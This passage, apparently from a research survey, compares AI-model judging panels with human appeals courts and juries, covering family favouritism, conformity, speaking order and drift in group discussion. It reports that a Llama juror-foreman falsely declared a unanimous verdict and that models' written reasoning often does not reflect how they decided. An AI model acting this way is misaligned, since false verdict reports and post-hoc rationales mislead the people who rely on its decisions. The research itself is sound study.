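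*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured a related tendency, which is to take sides when the evidence conflicts. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini judged 150 factual claims with evidence both for and against them. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, which is false for healthy people but less clear for patients with lung disease who wear tight masks for a long time. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Haiku alone gave a one-sided verdict on 84.0% of the claims, and the majority of the three models did so on 88.7%.

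That rise of 4.7 percentage points is statistically significant (95% interval 1.3 to 8.0), but it has more than one possible cause. Xu compares the panel with Haiku, not with the average of the panel's three members, so the other two may have taken sides more often than Haiku. A panel of three independent judges, each taking sides as often as Haiku, would have given one-sided verdicts 93% of the time. On a second dataset, which Xu built by joining contradictory passages from Wikipedia, the panel and Haiku gave one-sided verdicts equally often.

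The list of answers also pushed the models toward a side, since it had no option for conflicting evidence. When Xu added one and told the models in detail when to use it, the panel's rate of one-sided verdicts on the 150 claims fell to 18.7%. In about half of these remaining errors, all three models had taken the same side, and in the rest, two had outvoted a third that took neither side. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict cut the rate further, to 10.0%, but lowered accuracy from 78% to 67% on claims where the evidence did point one way.

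Models may share a leaning so widely that no member of a panel takes the minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, an omission the grading rules do not cover. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

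Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three answers an average of at least 5 points. Three others fell between the two camps. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, and it did not consistently score in the strict examiner's range. The 22 included large and small models from many companies, so choosing models from a wider mix of companies would not have restored the strict view. Three disputed answers are a small sample, but they show how an AI panel could be nearly unanimous on a question that divides experts.

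### Changing the model families on a panel

Judges can also favor the writing style of their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, both to write answers to 194 prompts and to judge which of two answers was better. No model judged its own answers, but a judge could come from the same family as the writer. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. Better writing alone cannot explain this difference, because the judges compared the same answers.

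Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, assigning it roughly twice the probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused the effect.

A panel with one judge from the same family as one of the writers gave a different result from a panel balanced across the four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results. Not all of these changes reflect favoritism, since replacing any judge will alter some close results. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel most often, in 58.3% of comparisons, but mostly because Gemma's choices depended on the order of the answers. Gemma picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the two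 answers swapped places, largely because it tended to choose whichever came first.

Awuni and colleagues tested models that were already old by 2026 and none of the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect may differ today. If the effect persists, it could matter in disputes where one party used an AI model to write its submission and the panel includes a model from the same family.

### When voting alone moderates

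Whether a vote moderates depends on where the members stand relative to the neutral point, defined here as an even split of verdicts between claimants and defendants. The table shows four panels of three, first with members who vote independently and then with members who all rank the cases by strength in the same order and differ only in how strong a claim must be to win.

| Each member's rate of voting for claimants | Average member | Panel, independent votes | Panel, same ranking of cases |
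|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 50%, 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70%, 70%, 30% | 57% | 62% | 70% |
| 70%, 60%, 55% | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 78% | 70% |

In the first panel, opposite leanings cancel out. The third panel's members also differ, but they all lean toward claimants, so the result does too. Models from different companies are more likely to produce this kind of result on the topics where nearly all of them lean left. Personas such as Wu's jurors could produce something like the first panel if the models keep to them.

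The second panel has two allies and one opponent, like many appeals court panels. If the members rank the cases alike, the opponent makes no difference, because the two allies always agree and outvote it whenever it disagrees. If the members vote independently, the opponent lowers the rate from 78% to 62%, but the panel still favors claimants more than its average member does.

Separate judgments can also be combined without majority voting. If the software picked one member's verdict at random in each case, the second panel would rule for claimants 57% of the time, the average of its members' rates. Averaging numerical judgments, such as damages or the severity of a sentence, also gives a lone dissenter some weight in every case. Neither method helps when all the members lean the same way.

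## Whether like-minded AI models push one another further

When AI models that lean the same way vote without discussion, counting their votes can magnify the shared leaning, but no model changes its own verdict. Discussion might also change the individual verdicts. Like-minded people who talk usually move further in the direction they already leaned, as French students did in Moscovici and Zavalloni's 1969 experiment.

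To test this on AI models, a researcher must record which side of neutral a panel's members were on before they talked. If panels that start on opposite sides of neutral all move in the same direction, the cause is something other than group polarization. Three studies allow at least part of this comparison, and their results differ. One used copies of a single model, another assigned members starting positions on one side of a scale, and the third gave members personas from the same political party.

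### Copies of one model discuss moral dilemmas

Keshmirian and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to single models and to groups of two or three copies of the same model. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and three Qwen models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B and QwQ), all current in the spring of 2025. In the main set of dilemmas, someone breaks a moral rule to achieve a better overall result. The models rated how acceptable the action was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

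A single model wrote one argument and gave a rating. In a group, the copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, ending every statement with a rating. They were instructed to work toward a consensus and adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Afterward, each copy wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

Groups rated breaking the rule as more acceptable than single models did. The effect was 0.31 (p < 0.0001) in a regression on the ratings, meaning that groups had about 1.36 (e^0.31) times the odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale. For example, if single models rated an action 5 or higher 30% of the time, groups would do so 37% of the time.

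The effect was larger (0.59) in personal dilemmas, where someone harms a person directly, for example by pushing one man to his death to save five. An effect of that size would raise the 30% to 44%. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several. The effect did not differ significantly between pairs and groups of three, but it did between models, ranging from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

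This does not appear to be group polarization. When rating personal dilemmas alone, all six models leaned toward calling the action unacceptable, with averages from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ. Polarization would have lowered these ratings, but they rose.

A group that moves toward neutral can also move past it. Keshmirian and colleagues print one full discussion, about a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. On a scale where 4 was neutral, the first copy rated choosing a child at 2 and the second rated it at 3. Neither copy lowered its rating at any point. Both reached 6 by the last round, and in private one went up to 7. The pair's average rating thus rose from 1.5 points below neutral to 2.5 points above it.

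Averaging can't explain a result so far outside the starting range. New arguments explain some of it, since the early statements introduced the parent's lack of free choice and the idea of "moral resilience". But the later statements mostly repeated these points in nearly the same words, and still raised the rating or suggested that it might be too low. This one discussion doesn't show how often groups end up on the other side of neutral.

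The averages could also hide some polarization. If single models rated a few of the dilemmas above 4, a rise on those would move the group further in the direction it already leaned. Separating the dilemmas that single models rated above 4 from those they rated below it would distinguish polarization from a general drift, because polarization would move the two sets in opposite directions, while a drift would move both up.

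The direction of the drift depended on both the model and the kind of harm. Keshmirian and colleagues tested a separate set of dilemmas in which someone allows harm by doing nothing, for example by not telling a friend about a partner's affair. In these dilemmas, groups became less accepting with GPT-4.1 (−1.92) and Gemma 3 (−1.05), but more accepting with Qwen2.5 (+0.85). When the harm came from an action, groups became less accepting with Qwen2.5 (−1.23) and more accepting with Qwen3 (+1.59).

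### What might cause the drift

Keshmirian and colleagues used further questionnaires to look for a cause and found that the patterns differed between models. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule only when breaking it did more good than harm. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favorable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which greater concern for consequences cannot explain. The researchers also report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but this is hard to interpret because the group effects they list for impartiality are negative for five of the six models.

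Another possible cause is the friendly tone of the discussions. The copies in the printed example open nearly every statement by praising the previous one. Keshmirian and colleagues used software that labels emotions in text, and it classified 33% of the groups' arguments as approving, compared with 12% of the single models'. Some of that approval was probably for the other copy rather than the action under discussion, but a model that has just written several approving paragraphs may then give the action a higher rating. Germar's human groups also rated both options in a dilemma as more acceptable than their members had alone.

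The extra writing might also contribute to the shift. Keshmirian and colleagues compared groups that wrote for six rounds with single models that wrote once. A useful control would be a single model that reconsidered its own answer six times. If its ratings rose just as much, the shift would not depend on having other members.

Two other studies are consistent with the idea that groups of similar models drift. In *When Debate Fails*, Oh, Jeong and colleagues argue that debate can amplify a model's biases instead of correcting them, and that copies of one model bring too few perspectives. Luca Aiello and coauthors gave agents the same view on a polarizing topic and had them discuss it, according to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. The agents moved away from that view, often toward liberal positions. Standard tests of single models did not detect this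 bias, so testing each member alone may not be enough to predict where a like-minded panel will end up.

### Four members who start on the same side

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, recreated Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with AI agents. Each group had four agents, who were assigned ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a question, an average of +1.5 on a scale from −3 to +3. The agents discussed the question until they agreed, and then each gave an individual rating. Liu and colleagues measured how far the average of these final ratings was from +1.5.

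They ran eight groups with each of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B, varying the wording of the instructions. All three models are more recent than those used in the moral dilemmas. Across the 24 groups, the average moved by −0.09, slightly toward neutral, with a standard deviation of 0.56. Treating the groups as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.33 to +0.15. A shift as large as that of the French students' groups, which moved 0.3 to 0.4 points away from neutral on the same scale, is therefore unlikely here.

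Most groups simply compromised. In 21 of the 24, the final average was between 1 and 2, close to where it had started.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether adding a sentence to every member's profile could produce polarization. Each sentence represented an explanation researchers had proposed for human groups. They predicted that four sentences would increase polarization and that the one about not holding up the group would reduce it. The table shows how each sentence changed the shift, compared with groups of the same model and wording that did not receive it.

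| What the added sentence told each member | Change in the shift | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | — | 2.5 |
| You prefer giving your real opinion to settling in the middle | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| You agree more easily with arguments that are new to you | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| You don't want to be the one holding up the group | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| You care about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |
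| The question is about fact, not opinion | −0.03 | 2.8 |

Only the sentence about not holding up the group had a statistically detectable effect in the predicted direction. Even that evidence is modest, because Liu and colleagues used 90% intervals and tested five sentences. At least one sentence would pass this test roughly one time in five even if none had any effect. The effect of the sentence about new arguments was nearly as large but less certain. If that effect is real, it would have turned the average shift of −0.09 into about +0.10, which is still very small.

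The sentence about giving one's real opinion made discussions two and a half times as long, but the ratings stayed near the middle. This fits persuasive arguments theory, which attributes shifts toward the extremes to new arguments. The four members of each group were the same model and differed mainly in their assigned number, so a member at +3 may not have known any arguments that a member at 0 didn't. If so, the longer discussions would have added repetition, as in the hypothetical damages panel whose members all knew the same arguments.

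Most discussions were also very short, averaging 2.5 turns. If each turn is one member's statement, groups often agreed before all four members had spoken. Such quick agreement seems to be common among AI agents. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for comparing AI groups with human ones, partly because role-playing models often converge too early. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza had agents with different personas and incentives debate difficult topics and found that they consistently ended up expressing very similar views.

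### Personas from the same party

Of the three studies, only *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) reports that like-minded agents became more extreme. The researchers gave copies of Llama 3.2 the personas of Republicans, Democrats or Americans with no stated party. The agents debated abortion, gun control, immigration and a factory that would harm the environment. Each debate had an opening statement, ten rounds of argument and a closing statement, and the researchers ran every set-up ten times.

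Another model, Mistral 7B, read each statement and scored how strongly the speaker agreed with a position, from 1 to 7. Bandaru and colleagues fitted a straight line to each agent's average score over the rounds. They counted a debate as an echo chamber if the lines sloped away from 4, the neutral score. For example, an agent whose score rose from 5 in the first round to 6 in the tenth would have a slope of about 0.11 points per round.

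When two Republican agents or two Democratic agents debated alone, they rarely moved away from neutral, which agrees with an earlier study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). But when a neutral agent joined them, the Republicans became more extreme on immigration, and the Democrats became more extreme on gun control and abortion. In the gun control debate, the neutral agent moved with the Democrats.

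Three of the eight combinations of party and topic met the criterion, only slightly more than chance would produce. The criterion requires both partisan agents' scores to slope away from neutral but sets no minimum steepness, so about two of the eight would have met it if the scores had only drifted at random. The contrast with the debates that had no neutral agent is also weak evidence. Even if none of those eight combinations met the criterion, a difference as large as three against zero would arise by chance about one time in five. Running each set-up ten times makes the averages less noisy but doesn't add topics.

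Partisan agents may appear more extreme when a neutral agent is present partly because they are keeping to their roles and following instructions. Bandaru and colleagues found that when two Republican agents debated alone, one usually dropped its persona and argued the other side. With a neutral agent present, both stayed closer to their assigned views. The partisan agents also had instructions to win over the neutral agent, which gave them a reason to argue more forcefully.

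The scoring method makes this difficult to rule out, because Mistral 7B scored the agents' text and the agents did not rate themselves. Bandaru and colleagues chose an outside scorer because they thought models rating themselves could amplify their own biases. But a speech meant to persuade can become stronger while the speaker's position stays the same. Berjawi et al. (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, measured wording and numerical opinions separately when a few persistently biased agents joined a neutral population. The agents' language became very similar even in set-ups where their numerical opinions moved only moderately. Scores based on text could therefore show a larger change than the agents' own ratings would.

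Bandaru and colleagues also gave some of the same-party agents a gender. Female Democrats took stronger positions on immigration than male ones (median scores of 6.43 and 5.64), and male Republicans supported a ban on one late-term abortion procedure more strongly than female ones (6.79 and 5.82). These medians measure how extreme the agents were, but not how far the debate moved them. The clearest movement was on immigration, where two female Democrats and a female neutral agent who knew one another's gender all moved away from neutral and ended close together.

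### The same personas in mixed debates

Bandaru and colleagues also ran debates with one Republican, one Democrat and one neutral agent, using five models: Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. The Republican usually moved toward the Democrat, while the Democrat and the neutral agent stayed near their starting positions. The neutral agent usually started closer to the Democrat.

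There were exceptions. With Llama 3.2, the Republican agent at first moved toward gun control, then reversed and opposed it more strongly. All three agents opposed building the factory, and the Republican agent's opposition grew during the debate.

The results of these debates and the same-party ones look only partly like the pattern on appeals courts. Republican agents were generally more moderate when debating a Democrat (dampening) and, on one topic, became more extreme when debating another Republican (amplification). Democratic agents became more extreme on two topics when debating each other, but barely moderated when debating a Republican.

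In some mixed debates, Bandaru and colleagues used different underlying models for different agents. The neutral agent did not side more with the partisan that shared its model. Early on, all the agents leaned toward the party that had spoken first, but most of this effect had disappeared by the closing statements.

Telling the agents that the debate was ending had a larger effect on the Republicans. Bandaru and colleagues measured it with the ratio

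R = (M − F) / (M − O)

where O is the agent's score in its opening statement, M its average in the middle rounds and F its final score. R is 1 if the agent returns to its opening position, 0 if it stays at its middle position, and negative if it moves further from where it opened. Republican agents averaged −2.18 when they gave a closing statement and −0.03 when the debate stopped without one. For example, a Republican that opened at 6 and averaged 5.5 in the middle rounds would end at about 4.4 with a ratio of −2.18.

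The ratio exaggerates small movements when the middle and opening scores are nearly equal, because it divides by a number close to zero. A few such debates could account for much of the average. The difference still suggests that an agent's last statement may not match the position it held during the discussion, which matters if a panel takes its verdict from the final round.

### Why the results differ

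Keshmirian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both told their groups to reach agreement, so that instruction alone can't explain why one set of groups drifted and the other didn't. The instruction may have had different effects because the members' starting ratings were closer together in one set than in the other. Members that start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 can agree by meeting in the middle. Copies that start at 2 and 3 are already close, so the instruction does little to keep their ratings from moving, and if one raises its rating, the other can agree by following. Bandaru and colleagues had their agents try to persuade a third party, a task that rewards strong statements more than compromise.

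The source of the members' opinions also matters. In the moral dilemmas, the copies argued from the view the model produced on its own, whereas Liu and colleagues assigned ratings and Bandaru and colleagues assigned political identities. If an agent stops playing its assigned role, the other agents may seem to have moderated it. The Republican agent that switched sides is an example, since its only debate partner was also assigned to be a Republican.

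Results also vary with the question and its wording. The moral drift appeared in personal dilemmas but not impersonal ones, and the party personas hardened on some topics but not others. With one wording of the members' profiles, Liu and colleagues' groups moved by −0.44, about five times the overall average. An experiment with a single prompt could therefore find substantial moderation even if a set of equivalent prompts would show almost none.

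Small differences between models could produce very different outcomes. According to *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a 2026 study that uses theory from physics, a shared bias emerges once the agents' conformity passes a critical level, which depends on their initial bias and on the randomness in their answers. To see why a threshold can exist, suppose a group leans 0.2 points to one side, and in each round every member takes a position equal to the group's current lean multiplied by a fixed number. If that number is 0.8, the lean shrinks to 0.16, then 0.13, and eventually disappears. If it is 1.25, the lean grows to 0.25, then 0.31, and so on until the members reach the end of the scale. In the study, mixing different agents made such a bias less likely to emerge.

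Personality may affect which side of such a threshold a group falls on. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used six models to run 991 simulations of a social network, each with a hundred agents. Networks of agents with similar personalities had less varied opinions than mixed networks, but were more divided into separate camps. He describes these uniform societies as consensual echo chambers. Making agents more open to new ideas increased polarization when they were disagreeable and reduced it when they were agreeable. But his agents saw a feed that favored posts close to their own opinions, whereas panel members normally read everything their colleagues write.

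No model appears in all three of the direct tests. Liu and colleagues used the newest models, but these were lighter models, not the strongest available in 2026. Stronger models might find more new arguments for their side, which would favor polarization, or they might be better at detecting when another model has only repeated information the group already had.

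## Mixed AI panels and who gives way

On mixed appeals panels, both sides compromise. AI models that start with different verdicts also usually end up agreeing, but often only one of them has changed its verdict. Which one changes depends partly on the models and partly on which one answers first.

### One thousand disputed dilemmas

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who had three models debate dilemmas posted on Reddit. The researchers collected posts from early 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated who was to blame, in pairs or all together. The researchers told the models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to switch to a wrong one just to agree.

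The table covers the simultaneous debates, in which both models gave a verdict before either read the other's. In sequential debates, the models took turns. Every figure in the table is a share of the 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
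| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

(The shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini or Claude, convergence was mostly one-sided. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas and later reached agreement on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so Gemini must have adopted GPT-4.1's original verdict in at least 284 of the 290 (98%). By the same reasoning, Claude adopted GPT-4.1's original verdict in at least 214 of the 245 disagreements it settled with GPT-4.1 (87%).

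Gemini's 41.2% is harder to interpret, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen's counts of the models that held out to the end imply that Gemini changed its verdict in only about 30% of the dilemmas. The agreement is one-sided on either figure, since GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict.

When GPT-4.1 and Gemini settled a disagreement through debate, GPT-4.1's verdict prevailed nearly every time, compared with half the time if one of the two verdicts had been picked at random. Before debate, GPT-4.1 had cleared the narrator of blame far more often than Gemini, so the debates mostly moved verdicts in that direction. Gemini's most common change was from blaming only the narrator to blaming only the other party.

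Claude and Gemini behaved more like judges on a mixed panel. They changed their verdicts about equally often, and each model's most common change was to finding both parties at fault. Claude usually reached that verdict after first clearing the narrator, and Gemini after first blaming the narrator alone. A panel of models with differing values can therefore converge on an intermediate verdict, but in these experiments it did so only when the models changed their verdicts at similar rates.

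Gemini's verdicts seem to have shifted before it read anything from a partner. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave it the dilemmas without a debate, it cleared the narrator in 26% to 27% of them, compared with 51% to 52% of the same dilemmas in the first round of the debates. The two prompts differed in other ways, so the prospect of a debate may not be the cause. Still, a model's first verdict under debate instructions may differ from the one it would give alone.

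### Measuring inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate a model's tendency to keep its own verdict (inertia) from its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have given (conformity). It assigns each of the five possible verdicts a score:

score = θ + φ + α × (own last verdict) + γ₁ × (earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (this round)

- θ is the model's general preference for that verdict, whatever the dilemma.
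- φ is how strongly the dilemma invites that verdict, whichever model is judging.
- α is inertia. It counts only if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round.
- γ₁ is conformity to earlier rounds, multiplied by how many times others gave that verdict then.
- γ₂ is conformity within the round, multiplied by how many others have already given that verdict in the current round. In simultaneous debates this number is always zero.

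The probability of a verdict is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the five verdicts' scores. Each coefficient therefore multiplies the odds of a verdict by a fixed factor. The table gives these factors, where 1 means no effect. It includes DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen later tested against the other three models.

| | Own last verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict in this round |
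|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.9 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

When GPT-4.1 and its partner give different verdicts in the first round of a simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 has an 86% chance of keeping its own in the second round (odds of 8.31 to 1.30). When it answers second in a sequential debate, it has no earlier verdict of its own and a 90% chance of copying its partner's (odds of 9.20 to 1). Both figures assume that it is choosing between only two verdicts and has no other reason to prefer either. Of the three original models, GPT-4.1 was thus the most likely to keep a verdict it had already given, but also the most likely to copy its partner when it had not yet given one.

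The estimate for Gemini's response to earlier rounds is almost exactly 1, which is puzzling because Gemini ended on GPT-4.1's verdict in at least 284 simultaneous debates. Perhaps Gemini, which had the weakest inertia, was mostly reconsidering the dilemma, and its second answer was often the verdict that the dilemma most invited. Or a single number may not be able to describe how Gemini behaved in both formats. Having Gemini answer twice with no partner would help decide between these explanations, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not run that control.

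Models that often change their verdicts can still fail to reach agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had the highest change rate (45%) but failed to agree with its partner in 28% to 31% of dilemmas, about twice as often as the larger Llama 3.1 70B. It had changed its verdict in many of the dilemmas where it and its partner still disagreed.

### How speaking order picks the winner

When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round. With the order reversed, only about 40% did. The two models agreed on 66% of the dilemmas when neither had seen the other's answer. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4.1 agreed more often after reading Claude's verdict, while Claude agreed less often after reading GPT-4.1's. Gemini also conformed when it went second, and roughly 90% of its debates with either partner ended in the first round.

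Claude usually adopted GPT-4.1's verdict when the two models debated simultaneously, but GPT-4.1 usually adopted Claude's when they took turns and Claude went first. A designer who chooses the speaking order may therefore be choosing, even unintentionally, which model's values determine the verdict.

In sequential debates with all three models, nearly every dilemma ended in agreement. Debates that Claude opened ended in one round almost 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the panel cleared the narrator in over 70% of dilemmas, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. In that order, Gemini spoke last and read two verdicts instead of one, and Claude's was the more recent.

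### Whether agreement reflects changed reasoning

A model's change of verdict, like a judge's, does not show whether it was persuaded. Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for signs of changed reasoning by comparing the values that the models appealed to in their explanations. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each explanation and chose up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication, and empathy. The overlap between two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across the two. Two lists of five with three in common contain seven distinct values, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

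When GPT-4.1 and Gemini settled a disagreement, the overlap between the labels a classifier gave their explanations rose from 0.27 in the first round to 0.42 in the last, compared with a rise from 0.23 to 0.27 when they never settled it. The other two pairs showed the same pattern. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's language of personal liberty after changing their verdicts, and when GPT-4.1 changed its verdict, it most often took up the language of empathy. The labels are rough, since two runs of the classifier on the same explanations overlapped by only 0.64, but that cannot easily explain a rise that occurs mainly when debates end in agreement.

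The models did more than copy a verdict, because their explanations changed along with it. This doesn't show that the new values caused the new verdict, since anyone defending the narrator is likely to mention the narrator's autonomy, whatever led them to that side. GPT-4.1 and Gemini had an overlap of about 0.42 even on dilemmas where they agreed from the start, so Gemini's reasons after changing sides looked like those it gave when it had never disagreed. This would happen if Gemini had been persuaded, but also if it had chosen a verdict first and then written reasons to fit.

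Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether models change their answers before or after writing out their reasoning. They had groups of three copies of a small model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B) debate questions about knowledge, values and safety. In some runs, they stopped a model after it read the others' messages but before it wrote any reasoning, and forced it to answer. When a model went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time for Qwen, 52% for Llama and 49% for Gemma. When models changed their answers after reconsidering without messages from others, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%.

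Roughly half or more of the changes in debate were therefore settled before the model wrote the reasoning that appears to justify them. The other models' arguments still mattered. When Batra and colleagues showed a model either the others' answers alone or their reasoning with the answers removed, the reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the combined influence on values questions. The models seem to respond to arguments they read, but their own written explanations are poor evidence of how they reached a decision.

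### How fast independent votes disappear

Discussion also makes a panel's votes less independent. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) studied seven judges from seven companies, including Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, as they decided whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the panel was unanimous on 39.5% before discussion, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after two more.

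Fischman's estimates for asylum appeals show a similar gap between how often judges initially agree and how often they decide unanimously, which a reluctance to dissent can explain. Shu's judges had no such reason to avoid dissent, so he repeated the second round under different conditions to learn why they converged. The table covers 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges received before answering again | Unanimous panels |
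|---|---|
| First answers, before any second look | 43% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

Reconsidering alone, with no information about the other judges, accounted for 80% of the rise. Seeing the others' reasons added only about four percentage points to the effect of seeing their verdicts alone. But what the judges read influenced the direction of their changes. In the full debate, 96% of changes went toward the majority of the other six judges, and when the verdicts shown were random, 90% went toward the more common verdict.

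Shu's result makes the missing control in the Reddit experiment more important, since Gemini might have shifted in some cases even without a partner. But the result may not apply to moral dilemmas, because code is either correct or not, and judges who look again may find the same error. Shu also had to drop more than half of the original 600 pieces of code because at least one judge gave an unreadable response, and the dropped pieces were much more often close calls. The panels may therefore have agreed more easily on the remaining code than they would have on the full set.

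The judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. On the same code, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after the first round, while GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed about a quarter of theirs. The ranking was almost identical when the other judges' verdicts were random, so on this task a model's readiness to change its verdicts depended little on whether the others' verdicts were informative.

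Batra and colleagues measured the loss of independence in effective votes, the number of independent votes that a panel's correlated votes are worth. On questions where the three copies had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left them with 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes. Copies that reconsidered as many times without reading one another's answers kept 1.70 to 2.10. A value of 1.05 implies a correlation of about 0.93 between the members' errors, so the second and third votes added almost nothing. Dissents disappeared even faster in Shu's panels, which, unlike these groups, were mixed.

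AI groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous after three rounds adopted the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, so the lone member's answer won at most 17% to 27% of the time. Fischman estimated that judges who compromised adopted the outnumbered judge's position more often, about a third of the time. A lone judge may do better because colleagues want to avoid a dissent and an AI majority has no comparable reason to avoid one.

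### Jurors who hardly move

Other AI panels barely change. *12 Angry AI Agents* recreates the jury from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a single juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. In each run, either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout played all twelve jurors. Each juror had a personality, arguments to raise and, in most runs, a first vote taken from the film. The jurors voted after every twelve statements and had to be unanimous to reach a verdict.

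Only one of the 18 runs ended in an acquittal, as the film does. The other 17 ended in hung juries. The table gives the average number of vote changes per run, with three runs in each condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| First votes taken from the film | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned first votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned votes, plus an instruction to weigh all the evidence and not cling to a first instinct | 1.0 | 6.0 |

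Personas probably explain much of this rigidity. The profile for one juror describes him as absolutely certain that the defendant is guilty, so changing his vote would mean abandoning the role. Removing the assigned votes left descriptions like this in place. The software also stopped a run after three votes in a row without a change, so no juror could be persuaded after that point.

*12 Angry AI Agents* attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. Comparing two models cannot test this hypothesis, especially since OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training. The pattern is also specific to the task. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, was among the quickest to change its verdicts on Shu's panels, where it was not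 asked to play a role.

A lone juror who won't change their vote can block a verdict, while a lone appeals judge can only dissent. The dissenting juror blocked the verdict in every run with assigned votes but never won an acquittal. With Llama, the foreman sometimes avoided a deadlock by falsely declaring the jury unanimous, and the text ended as if it were a film script. Software that relied on the foreman's declaration would have recorded a verdict that the jury had not reached.

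### A member who never yields

If most members of a panel compromise and one never does, averaging alone can pull the others toward that member's position, even if it offers no good arguments. Suppose member A stays at +3 while B and C start at −1, and in each round B and C move to the average of all three positions. B and C reach +0.33 after one round, +1.22 after two and +2.21 after four, and they get closer to +3 with each further round.

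In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed extreme agents, instructed never to change their position, in networks of 104 agents, each linked to about six others. In a scenario about a congressional election, with five extreme agents in the network, ordinary agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus moved 2.7 to 2.8 points toward the extreme on a seven-point scale. Those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.5 points in the first round but ended only 0.7 points from where they had started.

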